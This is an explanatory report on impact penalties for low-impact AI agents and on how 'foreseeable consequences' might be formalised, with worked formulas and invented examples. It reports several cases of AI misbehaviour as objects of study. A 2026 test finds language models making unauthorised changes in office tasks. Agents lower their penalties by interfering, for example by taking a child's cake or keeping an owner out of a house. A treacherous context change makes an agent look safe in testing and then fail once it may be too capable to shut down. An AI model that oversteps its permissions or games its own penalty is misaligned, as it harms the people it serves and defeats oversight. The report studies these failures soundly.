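# Which Consequences Count as Foreseeable in Impact Penalties for Low-Impact AI Agents

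## Why must an impact penalty say which consequences are foreseeable?

A low-impact agent is an AI system, so far mostly hypothetical, that completes its task while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. The usual proposal for building one is to subtract an impact penalty from the agent's score, which grows with the amount of change the agent causes. But every act has some effect on nearly everything that comes after it, so a penalty on all the change an agent causes would cover almost the whole future. Several researchers have therefore proposed penalising only foreseeable consequences, but they have disagreed about what "foreseeable" means.

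### What low impact is for

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from goals that sound harmless, such as making paperclips, filtering the spam in an email account, or curing one person's cancer. A weak system would pursue these in roughly the ways its owners expect. A very powerful one could end the spam by shutting down the internet and end the cancer by killing the patient, since nothing in the goals rules this out. The missing prohibitions could be written into the goal, but the list has no obvious end. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe a robot that knocks over a vase of water while moving a box across a room. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and a goal that mentions only the box does not penalise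 any of this. They consider penalising change to the environment in general, reasoning that people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking, so an arbitrary disturbance is more likely to do harm than good.

Arbital's *Low impact*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment that Eliezer Yudkowsky largely wrote, gives another reason for wanting a general penalty. Sorting changes into bad and harmless ones requires knowing a good deal about what humans value, which is complicated and easy to get wrong. "Disturb fewer things" may be a much simpler idea, which a machine could learn from a manageable amount of training. This is still a hope, as the article acknowledges.

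Software agents already make changes that their users have not authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of eleven language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of all runs the model made an unauthorised change, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to answer a customer's email. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the figure was 12.8%. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the test counted any change made before a clarifying question as a violation; on unambiguous tasks, the figure for goal-achieving runs was 4.1%. The test measures overstepped permission, which may or may not do harm, and it works because its makers could list the permitted changes for each task beforehand. An impact penalty is for cases in which nobody can write that list. *Small agents should know what their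 tools do* (2026) treats overstepped permission and the side effects that impact penalties address as one concern under several names, and traces it to earlier research on side effects in reinforcement learning.

### The form of the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's overall objective as

U = u − μR

Here u is the task utility, which measures how well the agent has done its job. R is the penalty, which measures how much the agent has changed the world, and the weight μ sets how much each unit of impact counts against u. The proposal requires u to have an upper bound that is not too hard to approach, while R has none. Otherwise the agent could accept an enormous penalty for an even larger gain. Stuart Armstrong had sketched the same arrangement in an earlier LessWrong post, *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed*. His example was a paperclip maker whose utility rises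 with each paperclip up to a thousand and then stays flat, so further impact cannot raise it.

Choosing the weight μ is difficult even if R is exactly right. The agent does nothing when μ is very large, so designers would naturally start there and lower μ until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe, because the designers might take a million small steps with the agent still doing nothing, and the next step might skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one.

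Much of the later work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, so this report uses its vocabulary throughout. Suppose a household robot has to carry a basket of laundry to the washing machine. A vase stands in the hall, and a child is eating a slice of cake in the kitchen.

- A *state* is a description of the whole house at one moment, including the robot, the basket, the vase and the cake.
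- An *action* is something the robot can do at that moment, such as taking a step.
- A *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state.
- The *reward* is the number the robot receives after each action, say 10 when the basket arrives.
- The *null action* is the action that designers designate as doing nothing, here standing still.
- The *baseline* is the state or course of events with which they compare the robot's effects.
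- The *world model* is the part of the robot, or a separate system, that predicts what will follow from an action.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the null action as having the same effect as turning the agent off for that time step. At every step, the agent receives the task reward minus a weight times the new state's deviation from the baseline. This is Armstrong and Levinstein's formula applied step by step.

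The choice of baseline affects what the robot is penalized for. If the baseline is the house as it stood when the robot started, the cake's disappearance counts as a deviation, and the robot can lower its penalty by taking the cake away from the child. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant to test for this kind of interference, and agents with a starting-state baseline did interfere. If the baseline is instead the house as it would have been had the robot done nothing, the cake's disappearance adds no penalty because it would have happened anyway, but a broken vase still counts. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which the AI never came on. Another common choice, the stepwise inaction baseline, is what would have happened had the agent taken the null action at the latest step. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes comparison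 with inaction as the typical approach.

Inaction is not always safe. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box, and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of a system that stops steering a car on a highway. An inaction baseline also cannot be observed, because the robot either acts in the house or stands still, and a world model has to predict the outcome that doesn't happen. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) therefore divides the problem of low impact into the choice of baseline, the measure of difference, and the world model that supplies the predictions.

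### Why counting every effect fails

The most obvious way to measure difference is to let R be the number of things in the world that turn out differently than they would have under the baseline. Arbital objects that when a person twitches a thumb, the moving atoms exert a tiny gravitational pull on everything else, and the disturbance eventually reaches atoms on the other side of the galaxy. In his LessWrong post, Armstrong points out that if the plant in his back garden were a different species, the atoms of the sun would be in different positions within eight minutes, and that the same would be true if he had merely thought of the wrong name for the plant. Whatever the robot does in the hall changes everything being counted, so the penalty R takes its highest possible value for every action.

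The invented numbers below, with μ set to 1, illustrate the effect on the robot's choices. The robot can go round the vase, go through it and save some time, or break a hole in the laundry room wall and save even more time.

| Action | Task utility u | Working penalty R | u − R | Saturated penalty R | u − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go round the vase | 8 | 1 | 7 | 100 | −92 |
| Go through the vase | 9 | 4 | 5 | 100 | −91 |
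| Break through the wall | 10 | 60 | −50 | 100 | −90 |

Without any penalty, the robot prefers the wall. A working penalty reverses this preference and makes the robot go round the vase. The saturated penalty subtracts 100 from every score, so the wall still ranks first. The designers can't fix this by adjusting μ, because a constant multiplied by any weight is still a constant. The robot therefore behaves as though there were no penalty, as Arbital predicts.

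Lindner and colleagues predict instead that an agent in a very sensitive environment will refuse to act. Both predictions are correct, and which one applies depends on the null action. If the baseline is a world in which nobody ever switched the robot on, a robot standing idle in the hall has also changed everything, so standing still receives the full penalty of 100, like the other actions. The stepwise baseline compares standing still with itself, so the penalty is zero. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) gives this as a reason for adopting that baseline. Standing still then scores 0 in the table, against −90 or worse for everything else, so the robot does not move the laundry. If the designers lower μ to 0.095 to get the robot to work, breaking the wall scores 0.5, going through the vase −0.5, and going round it −1.5. The first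 action that the weaker penalty allows is the most destructive of the three, because it has the highest task utility and the penalty is the same for all of them.

Saturation has occurred in experiments, though for a reason other than ubiquitous causation. One measure that Krakovna and colleagues tested penalises the agent according to how hard it is to return to the baseline state, up to a maximum of 1 when return is impossible. In a small grid world, the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box into a corner is permanent, while pushing it to the side leaves it movable. Neither push allows an exact return, however, because even after moving the box back, the agent is on the wrong side of it. Both pushes therefore receive the full penalty of 1, which gave the agent no reason to take the slightly longer, safer path. This happened with every baseline they tried. The environment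 is a toy one, but the result shows the mechanism operating in a running agent.

R could measure how far things move, not merely whether they move, so that the twitch of a thumb counts for almost nothing, but this works poorly in chaotic systems, where tiny differences soon grow into large ones. Arbital raises this problem for one such measure, the expected distance between the outcome of a policy and the outcome of the null action. Weather is the standard example. If the flap of a butterfly's wing can decide whether a hurricane forms a year later, then a robot that opens a window changes the atmosphere about as much as any action could. The distance is large whatever the agent does. Worse, if the air will end up somewhere else anyway, the agent incurs no extra penalty by moving it to wherever suits the task.

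### Good behaviour in training, and bad behaviour later

The agent computes its penalty from a world model, so only the influence that the model represents can saturate the penalty. Suppose that during training the laundry robot has a crude model, which contains fifty household objects and links each action only to the objects the robot touches. Going round the vase then alters two of them and breaking the wall perhaps thirty. The penalty separates the two actions, the robot goes round, and its testers are satisfied. Later the robot acquires a better model, in which footsteps stir the air and the air moves dust and curtains. Every action now alters all fifty objects and everything beyond them. The robot's case has moved from the working columns of the table to the saturated ones, even though the formula for R is unchanged.

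Arbital calls this a treacherous context change, and adds that the critical point might come only after the system had become too intelligent for anyone to shut it down. That last claim assumes a great deal about how future systems will develop, but the rest of the argument requires only that a model gain detail between testing and use, and that the penalty count whatever the model contains. Lindner and colleagues similarly expect paralysis to grow more pronounced in agents that predict the detailed consequences of their actions well. They reject keeping the agent's predictions poor, because an agent needs good predictions to avoid side effects. Naiff and Goel state the general requirement that an agent's assessment of what is low-impact should not drift away from the human one as the agent learns more about the world. They found little work on how to ensure this.

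### The breakfast and the lightning strike

Ignoring atoms and comparing only things people care about does not avoid the problem, because a trivial act can change something important. Armstrong and Levinstein agree that it doesn't matter whether the American president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been. But they also give an example in which an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice rather than Bob, and Alice wins as a result.

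Any sensible list of important variables would include who won the election. Judged by its actual consequences, the breakfast had a very large impact, but Armstrong and Levinstein hold that it should not count as high impact, because any number of minor causes could have changed the result of such a close election. They therefore ask instead which changes can be predicted *ex ante*, or beforehand, from the fact that the AI is on. Someone who knew only that the AI would be making breakfast would not have changed their estimate of Alice's chances. The case would be different if the AI had studied the voter, worked out how apricots affect him, and served them to get Alice elected. The meal and the result would be the same, but an election forecast made before breakfast would now depend on what the AI was going to serve.

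The resulting patch, which Yudkowsky's article illustrates with the weather, is to evaluate impact only over foreseeable consequences. A lightning strike the agent knows about counts, but its unknown effects on future hurricanes do not. An agent that plans to destroy a target with lightning must be able to predict roughly where the bolt will fall, so the penalty applies to the strike. The same manipulation of the atmosphere will also change which hurricanes form a year later, but so would opening a window, and in neither case can the agent predict which hurricanes or where. The patch thus removes the part of R that is the same for all actions and keeps the part that differs between them, which was missing from the saturated column of the table. The patch also fits ordinary usage. Naiff and Goel observe that people who talk about avoiding side effects usually mean effects that someone could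 have predicted to some extent.

Yudkowsky offers the patch without much confidence, because it seems to confuse what happens with what the agent knows. He asks whether it would permit releasing a poison if the victims are unknown. The patch includes no formula for converting a change in a forecast into a number R. It also leaves open whether the forecast should be the agent's own or that of a better-informed predictor, and how much of the future the forecast must cover.

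## How can foreseeability be written as a formula?

Stuart Armstrong sketched several formulas for the penalty R in his 2012 LessWrong post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, and Armstrong and Levinstein developed most of them three years later. Each formula starts from two forecasts, one of the world with the agent running and one without it, but the formulas differ in what they compare between the two. Neither work reports an experiment, so small invented cases are the easiest way to see how each formula behaves.

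### The switch and the two forecasts

Forecasting the world without the agent requires a specific event that could have kept the agent off. Armstrong and Levinstein suppose that the designers turn the agent on by sending a signal along a wire, and that something noisy in the wire's path, such as an unstable gas, has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. X is the event that the signal gets through and the agent turns on, and ¬X is the event that the signal is blocked and the agent stays off. P(W|X) is then the probability of a world W given X, and P(W|¬X), the baseline, is the probability of the same world given ¬X. The chance of a blocked signal can be as small as the designers like, as long as it isn't zero, because P(W|¬X) doesn't depend on how likely ¬X is.

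X has to be random. In the discussion under the 2012 post, Armstrong imagines a switch that depends on a politician who has promised to turn the agent on. If the agent stays off, that may be evidence that the politician has a brain tumour, and the two forecasts will differ for reasons unrelated to the agent.

People may also behave differently because they know that the agent is running. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest sealing it in a box that hides from outsiders whether the agent is on. The box is meant to remove differences caused by the agent's mere existence, rather than to contain the agent, so that the remaining differences come from its decisions.

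In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a master AI's only action is to write the source code of a second AI, the disciple. The random event determines whether that code reaches the outside world or disappears. The master calculates the penalty for each program it might send before it sends any of them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped Armstrong with the post, stresses in the discussion that the penalty refers to the AI's beliefs at that moment.

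### Difference of predictions and predicted difference

In the 2012 post, Armstrong interprets |P(W|X) − P(W|¬X)| as a *difference of predictions*. He wants the agent to estimate P(W|X) and P(W|¬X) separately, then subtract. The agent could instead directly estimate how much the actual world with it will differ from the actual world without it, which gives a *predicted difference*. Armstrong rejects this alternative because of chaos. If he suspects that switching the agent on will make a hurricane strike somewhere else, he knows that the difference between the two worlds is large, even though he has no idea where the hurricane will strike in either one.

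Suppose one hurricane will strike one of 100 coastal regions next year, each with a 1% chance. The agent opens a window, and the disturbance redraws the region at random. Every region still has a 1% chance, so the forecasts with and without opening the window are identical, and the difference of predictions is 0. But two independent draws from 100 regions match only 1% of the time, so the actual worlds differ with probability 0.99.

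In symbols, if V is the region struck, the two measures are

difference of predictions = D( P(V|X), P(V|¬X) )

predicted difference = E[ d(V_on, V_off) ]

D compares two probability distributions, d compares two actual outcomes, and E is the expected value. A simple d is 1 if the regions differ and 0 if they match. A simple choice for D is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the gaps between the two probabilities of each outcome. It runs from 0 for identical forecasts to 1 for forecasts that have no outcome in common. The table applies both measures to four things the agent might do. In the third row, the agent re-draws the region with a 10% chance for region 17 and equal chances for the other regions.

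| What the agent does to the air | Chance that region 17 is struck | Difference of predictions | Predicted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Stirs it at random | 1% | 0 | 0.99 |
| Makes a strike on region 17 likelier | 10% | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Steers the hurricane to region 17 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The predicted difference gives the same number to opening a window and to aiming a hurricane, so it is saturated in the same way as the laundry robot's penalty. The difference of predictions gives them different numbers. The example assumes that stirring the air leaves every region at exactly 1%, and whether real chaotic systems behave this way is a separate question.

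The first two rows also show that the two forecasts do not determine the predicted difference. The forecasts are the same in both rows, but the predicted difference is 0 in one and 0.99 in the other. To compute the predicted difference, the agent also needs to know how the outcomes with and without it are paired. The chance that the two outcomes differ is always at least the total variation distance between the forecasts. The difference of predictions is therefore the amount of change that would remain under any pairing.

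Later restatements have not always preserved this distinction. Taylor et al. (2016) describe the proposal as a divergence between two distributions of V, a variable that summarises the world in a few key features: its distribution if the system carries out its policy, and its distribution if the system carries out a policy of doing nothing. This is a difference between predictions. They suggest using the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one forecast into the other. If the 100 regions lie in a row, moving a strike that is certain to happen from region 17 to region 18 gives a distance of 1, and moving it to region 90 gives a distance of 73, while the total variation distance is 1 in both cases. Stirring the air at random still gives a distance of zero, because it doesn't change the forecast.

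Naiff and Goel restate the proposal for an agent that moves between states. As an example of a penalty, they give a predicted difference: the expected value of the largest gap between the features of the actual state and those of the baseline state. Suppose there is one feature per region, equal to 1 if the hurricane strikes there. The largest gap is then 1 whenever the hurricane strikes a different region than in the baseline, so the penalty for opening the window is 0.99. Naiff and Goel offer this formula as one choice among many. They also call for a measure of predictable impact, and a divergence between the two forecasts would come closer to providing one.

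### Coarse-graining

A full description of a world includes whether the agent is running (X) or off (¬X), so no complete world can occur under both conditions. If the agent compares complete worlds one by one, its forecasts for X and ¬X therefore do not overlap, however little the agent does.

Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by coarse-graining, which means treating worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen list of variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or billions of such variables, and as varied a list as possible, so that an agent could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. V_w is the list of values that the variables take in world w, and all worlds with the same list form one cell.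 A continuous quantity such as air pressure first needs dividing into ranges. The penalty is

R = max over w of |P(V_w|X) − P(V_w|¬X)|

For each cell, the agent estimates the cell's probability if the agent is on and if it is off, then takes the difference. R is the largest of these differences.

Nobody has to measure the billions of variables, because they serve only to define the cells, and their definitions can be imperfect. For example, the stock exchange's closing numbers could be defined as whatever comes down a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire would carry noise or nothing, but its output would still sort worlds into cells. Armstrong argues in the discussion under his post that this makes the task much easier than writing down human values, since a physicist can define iron in the atmosphere far more readily than anyone can define love. The designers must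 leave out variables that depend too directly on X. The agent's electricity consumption would always differ between the two forecasts, but the whole county's consumption may be acceptable if ordinary variation hides the agent's share.

Foreseeability enters this formula through the limits on what the agent can predict. As Armstrong and Levinstein point out in a footnote, if the agent has trouble predicting a cell, its two probabilities for that cell are likely to be close together. Small inadvertent effects then add little to R, while large deliberate ones add a lot. Armstrong therefore looked for variables that respond chaotically to small disturbances but somewhat predictably to large ones. The Dow Jones index could be a bad choice, because if the company that built the agent is about to sell shares, the agent may work out how its own success would affect the index, and the penalty would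 then lead it to do nothing. The volatility of the index might be harder to foresee, and so more suitable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the same discussion that such an agent would end up using vast amounts of technology to force the variables back to their baseline values. Christiano replied that the agent can always do nothing and incur no penalty. If the task utility lies between 0 and 1, the agent will therefore never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. The designers need a penalty that is reliably at least 1 for a massive intervention. This answers the objection only if R is large when the upheaval is large, and R may not be large when it is computed as the maximum over cells.

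### Testing the maximum

The following calculation does not come from either of Armstrong's works. Take 20 yes-or-no variables, which together define 2^20, or 1,048,576, cells. The first variable is whether the elected government is still in office. Each of the other 19 is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the rest. Without the agent, the government is certain to survive, so the forecast spreads evenly over the 524,288 cells in which it does. With the agent, the government is certain to fall, so the forecast spreads evenly over the other 524,288. Each cell has a probability of 1/524,288 in one forecast and zero in the other, so the largest gap in any cell, and therefore R, is about 0.0000019. But the total variation distance between the forecasts is 1, the highest value it can take.

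If the task is worth at most 1 and the weight μ is 1, the agent loses about two millionths of a point for bringing down the government. The designers could set μ to 524,288 so that it loses a full point instead. But some forecasts put nearly all their probability on a single cell, for instance when the agent works somewhere quiet and predictable. With that μ, the penalty for shifting one percentage point of probability out of the cell would be more than 5,000 points, and the agent would refuse to do anything. The size of R depends on how uncertain the rest of the world is, so no single value of μ suits both settings.

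Adding more variables makes this worse. Each additional independent yes-or-no variable splits every cell in two and halves R. With 30 variables, the penalty for the coup is about two billionths, and with a billion variables it is effectively zero. Armstrong and Levinstein argue the opposite, that each new variable makes it harder for the agent to find an unintended high-impact plan because the agent has to satisfy all the constraints at once. That would be true if each variable imposed its own limit, but the formula compares whole cells. They add that softer versions of the maximum could also work, so they were not committed to this one.

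Armstrong used whole cells so that two worlds that differ in one variable would count as being as different as two worlds that differ in all of them. Otherwise, the undisturbed variables could offset the disturbed one. In the discussion under the 2012 post, he compares the variables to security cameras. A guard who hears that every camera shows no intruder, except for camera 5, which has broken for some reason, should not conclude that all is well. Dividing worlds into cells makes a difference in one variable count fully, but looking at only one cell at a time loses this property.

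Total variation keeps the cells and adds up the gaps between them. The coup's penalty is then 1 whether there are 20 variables or 20 billion, and adding variables never lowers it. Another repair is to forecast each variable separately and let R be the largest gap for any one of them. The coup's penalty is again 1, because of the variable for the government. But this version can miss changes in how variables combine. Suppose a town has two hospitals and, without the agent, exactly one is open each day, with equal probability. The agent changes the schedule so that both open on half the days and both close on the other half. Each hospital is still open with probability one half, so the single-variable penalty is 0, even though the town now has no open hospital on half the days. The total variation distance is 1.

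In principle, total variation over the joint cells is therefore the best of these measures, but an agent may be unable to estimate it. Suppose the agent simulates 1,000 futures with itself on and 1,000 with itself off, and that the true forecasts are identical and spread evenly over the million cells. The two sets of simulations will have only about one cell in common, so the estimated distance will be about 0.999, although the true distance is 0. For a single yes-or-no variable, the same simulations would give an error of about two percentage points. Designers who have to rely on simulation would do better to compare single variables and the combinations they have reason to care about, such as whether any hospital is open. Changes in combinations nobody thought of can then go unpenalised.

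### The value of knowing that the agent is on

Armstrong began *The mathematics of reduced impact* from the thought that, when a superintelligent AI is about to pursue some goal without restraint, its goal is the most important fact anyone could know about the future. If an AI has low impact, learning that it is running should matter much less. Armstrong and Levinstein turn this into a formula by asking how much the news would change the expected value of the future by many different standards:

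R = max over u' and S of |E(u'|S, X) − E(u'|S, ¬X)|

Here u' is one of a large set of utility functions, each of which scores whole futures. S is a collection of facts, all compatible with the agent being either on or off. For each u' and S, the agent computes the expected score given that it is on and given that it is off, and R is the largest difference between the two across all u' and S. The paper suggests that an AI could choose the utility functions, aiming to include everything humans may care about, and that designers could add others as a precaution. Any function that directly values the agent being on or off must be excluded.

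This formula, unlike the maximum over cells, accounts for how much a change matters. If the agent re-draws the hurricane's target at random, every expected score stays the same and R is 0, as long as S contains nothing that helps predict the weather.

However, taking the maximum over S makes the formula count some unforeseeable consequences as high impact. The capricious voter votes for Alice because the AI gave him apricots for breakfast. If S contains the facts that the other votes are exactly tied and that apricots will make him choose Alice, then knowing that the AI is on settles the election, and the gap is large for any utility function that depends on who wins. Nobody knew those facts at breakfast, and they might have had one chance in a million of being true, but the formula takes the largest gap over all collections of facts, however unlikely. It therefore counts the breakfast as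 high impact, which foreseeability was supposed to prevent. Averaging over S according to its probability, or allowing S to contain only what the agent knows, would remove the problem.

The 2012 post has a related idea that Armstrong never reduced to a formula. He asks whether X changes the relative importance of other facts, rather than how important X itself is. In a year without a superintelligent AI, the name of the next American president matters more than whether some complicated pattern of lights and sounds could take control of a human mind. If an AI intends to seize power that year, the pattern matters more. A penalty on such reversals would limit the agent to using facts that were going to be important anyway, and in the same proportions. Armstrong thought this would be very hard to evade, but he had no clear way to measure the importance of a fact.

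### Undetectability

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider someone who may have lived in nineteenth-century London, but of whom no record survives. If investigators with all the evidence in the world today could not tell whether this person had existed, the person's impact was surely low. By the same reasoning, an agent has low impact if nobody could later work out whether it was ever turned on.

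The formula involves two forecasters. P' is the agent's own probability estimator, which has limited computing power like any real system. P is an ideal version of it with no such limits. The agent cannot run P, but P' can hold estimates of what P would conclude. Let b be the background information from before X, and let g be an event in some slice of the future, for which they suggest a date 50 years on. The penalty is

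R = E'( |P(g|X, b) − P(g|¬X, b)| )

where E' is an expected value according to P'. The agent estimates how far the ideal forecaster's probability for g would change on learning that the agent was on. The aim is for R to be 0.

This formula combines the two measures that the hurricane example separated. The expression between the bars is the difference between two predictions made by P, which the agent has to estimate. Suppose that b contains enough detail for P to calculate the weather exactly. P then predicts that the hurricane will strike region 17 if the agent is on and, say, region 42 if it is off. The agent cannot predict either region, but it expects P's two predictions to differ with probability 0.99, so R is 0.99 for opening a window. The difference between the agent's own forecasts is 0. Changing the forecaster from P' to P therefore turns the penalty back into a predicted difference.

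Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an unlimited forecaster with access to the whole slice might always detect the agent, so they ask how much evidence it would need. P receives a random sample containing a proportion ρ of the data in the slice. For each sample size, the agent compares the probability of the data given X with their probability given ¬X. The agent counts as detected once the expected ratio of these probabilities, taken either way round, exceeds 10, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. With a ratio of 10, someone who had thought X and ¬X equally likely would become about 91% sure of the answer. An agent that has reorganised the world will have left traces everywhere, so a tiny sample will be enough to detect it.

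The measure adds up small effects that would barely affect a penalty on single variables. Suppose the future holds a million independent records, and the content of each is 1.01 times as likely with the agent on as with it off. Together, 232 of these records reach a ratio of 10, because 1.01^232 is slightly more than 10, so P needs only about 0.02% of the records.

As printed, though, the formula has the wrong sign, because it sets R equal to the smallest ρ at which detection occurs. An agent that rebuilt every city might be detectable from 0.01% of the data, giving R = 0.0001, while a careful agent might escape notice until P had seen 60%, giving R = 0.6. The objective u − μR would then penalise the careful agent more. The paper's text makes the intention clear, and replacing ρ with 1 − ρ would put the two agents in the right order.

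### Comparing the shapes of the forecasts

Choosing variables, utility functions or samples takes a good deal of judgement, so Armstrong and Levinstein look for a comparison that needs less of it. Without a powerful agent, the forecast should spread over many possible futures. A powerful agent pursuing a goal would concentrate the forecast on the futures it prefers. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest comparing descriptions of the two forecast distributions, such as their means, variances and peaks, without matching up particular worlds.

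In the hurricane example, this works well at both extremes. Stirring the air leaves the forecast flat, and steering the hurricane to region 17 turns it into a single spike. But a forecast can change a lot without changing shape. If Alice has a 70% chance of election without the agent and Bob has 30%, an agent that swaps their chances leaves a distribution with the same two peaks. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this kind of weakness, noting that an agent might produce a forecast that formally resembles the baseline but in practice describes a world reorganised around the agent's goal. Nobody would know, because the comparison is so abstract.

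Statisticians have standard measures of how far one distribution lies from another, of which the best known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compare the forecast without the agent to the forecast with it, one takes each world's probability without the agent, multiplies it by the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, and adds up the results:

D_KL = sum over w of P(w|¬X) × log( P(w|¬X) / P(w|X) )

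Every world in which the agent stayed off has some probability given ¬X and none given X, so the ratio of the two divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. This happens for harmless and destructive agents alike, so the divergence could not be used as a penalty to distinguish them. Coarse-graining, which groups worlds into cells, helps because a cell can contain both worlds where the agent is on and worlds where it is off. But the divergence is still infinite if even one cell is possible without the agent and impossible with it.

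Armstrong and Levinstein suggest looking among divergences that have an upper bound, and leave open whether any would work. A bound alone is not enough, because total variation cannot exceed 1 but equals 1 for every agent when applied to complete worlds. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong had considered measuring how much extra information it takes to describe one forecast given the other, but he noticed a different loophole. The shortest description of the forecast with the disciple might just be the master's source code and the statement that X = 1, which could be very short even if the disciple went on to transform the world.

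### Foreseeable consequences that the designers want

The most foreseeable consequence of an agent's work is usually the one its owner asked for, and all of these formulas penalise it. Taylor et al. imagine a system that builds a house. The owner would normally live in it for years, which would affect the owner's career and the local economy. The system can predict these effects, so it can lower its penalty by building the house and then keeping the owner out. Taylor et al. suggest using the causal structure of the world model to exempt whatever follows from achieving the goal. This would also exempt the collapse of a badly designed house, since that follows from building it too.

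Armstrong and Levinstein exempt an intended effect by adding it to both forecasts. If the agent's only job is to send a message O, the penalty becomes

R = max over w of |P(V_w|X, O) − P(V_w|¬X, O)|

This only makes sense if O is possible when the agent is off, so the proposal adds a device that sends a random message in that case. The baseline is then a world where the agent is off and the device happens to send the same message. The message's effects appear in both forecasts and cancel, but anything else the agent does, such as escaping from its box, still counts. The penalty does not restrict the message's content, which could be dangerous.

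A variant puts some restriction on the content of the agent's recommendation. The agent recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the agent is off, a random device picks one. Both forecasts assume a later announcement that the chosen stock did better than all the others, which has a probability of one in a thousand without the agent. A world in which the agent's choice did best must then resemble a world in which a lucky guess did best. The agent can therefore make a good outcome more likely but has little room to bring about a new kind of outcome.

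### How much improbable consequences count

Most side effects that worry designers are unlikely on any given occasion, and the formulas differ greatly in how they treat unlikely consequences. Suppose a plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that would have a one-in-a-billion chance without the agent.

With the maximum over cells, or with total variation, the catastrophe adds at most 0.001 to R, the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unusual reading on a barometer in Dhaka. Both measures depend only on how much probability moves, not on how severe the outcome is. If μ is 1, the agent will accept the risk of catastrophe in return for an improvement of 0.002 in its task.

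The likelihood ratio, by contrast, responds strongly to anything that would almost never happen without the agent. The catastrophe is a million times more likely with the agent on than with it off. If one averages the ratio over the futures that the agent expects when it is on, the catastrophe contributes 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, which is far above the threshold of 10. The formula would respond just as strongly to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmless novelty, such as a pile of gravel in a shape that no pile had ever had before.

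The formula with many utility functions can account for severity because it multiplies an outcome's probability by its score. But if the scores have no limit, very remote possibilities can dominate the total. Yudkowsky warns that a penalty must not grow faster than the probabilities shrink. If each scenario in a series is half as likely as the one before but three times as severe, it adds one and a half times as much to the penalty. The fortieth scenario has a probability of about one in a trillion and adds about 11 million. An agent with this penalty would ignore its task and the vase in the hall and work only on making the most remote scenarios slightly less likely. If each scenario is only one and a half times as severe as the last, the contributions shrink by a quarter each time, and the fortieth adds about 0.00001.

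Yudkowsky had seen a proposal on a whiteboard whose penalty could grow without limit, because it was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero. The undetectability formula would have the same defect if its sign were corrected by using 1/ρ, which grows without limit as ρ approaches zero. Using 1 − ρ avoids this. He adds that this fault, like saturation, might appear only after testing. Limiting every utility function to scores between 0 and 1 prevents it, because no outcome can then contribute more than its own probability. However, the worst outcomes must then all fit near one end of the scale, so a disaster that kills a million people scores almost the same as one that kills everyone.

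## Do chaotic consequences drop out of the agent's predictions?

The 100-region example assumed that every region keeps its 1% chance of a hurricane when the agent opens a window. If so, opening the window adds nothing to the difference of predictions. Yudkowsky, Christiano and a commenter with the username wedrifid argued in 2012, under Armstrong's post, about whether real chaos works this way. Their disagreement is partly about arithmetic, which we can settle with a small model, and partly about how many consequences are chaotic.

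### Sneezes and electrons

Yudkowsky objected that a sealed box cannot stop the butterfly effect, because the effects of a transistor firing differently inside it would still spread outwards and grow.

Christiano accepted that shuffling electrons might change the world a great deal. But the penalty depends on the agent's beliefs, and the agent would give nearly the same probability to any particular event whichever way it shuffled the electrons. He compared this to a coin he will toss tomorrow, since nothing he does today significantly changes the chance of heads.

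Yudkowsky answered with the example of an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whose one-word reply makes somebody sneeze and so prevents a hurricane. Christiano replied that the sneeze would not change the total probability of a hurricane, because a great many other events contribute about as much. He suggested thinking of the hurricane as the *exclusive-or* (XOR) of a million events. An XOR of yes-or-no events is true when an odd number of them happen, so changing any one event always changes the result. This makes XOR a simple model of extreme sensitivity.

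### The arithmetic of XOR

Suppose the agent controls one event, the sneeze, and has to guess the others. It guesses each one correctly with probability (1 + d)/2, where d is 0 if it guesses at random and 1 if it is always right. An agent that is right 95% of the time has d = 0.9.

With two other events, the agent correctly judges whether their total is odd or even if both of its guesses are right or both are wrong. If its errors are independent, the probability of this is

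(1 + d₁)/2 × (1 + d₂)/2 + (1 − d₁)/2 × (1 − d₂)/2 = (1 + d₁d₂)/2

The two events together act like a single event whose d is d₁d₂, and each further event multiplies this by its own d. Let D be the product of the d values for all N other events. The agent's probability for the hurricane is then (1 + D)/2 with one choice about the sneeze and (1 − D)/2 with the other. The choice changes this probability by D, which is also the total variation distance between the two forecasts.

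The table gives the shift for 1,000 other events.

| Accuracy on each event | d | Wrong guesses expected | Shift in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9 | 50 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 99.5% | 0.99 | 5 | 0.00004 |
| 99.95% | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 99.995% | 0.9999 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

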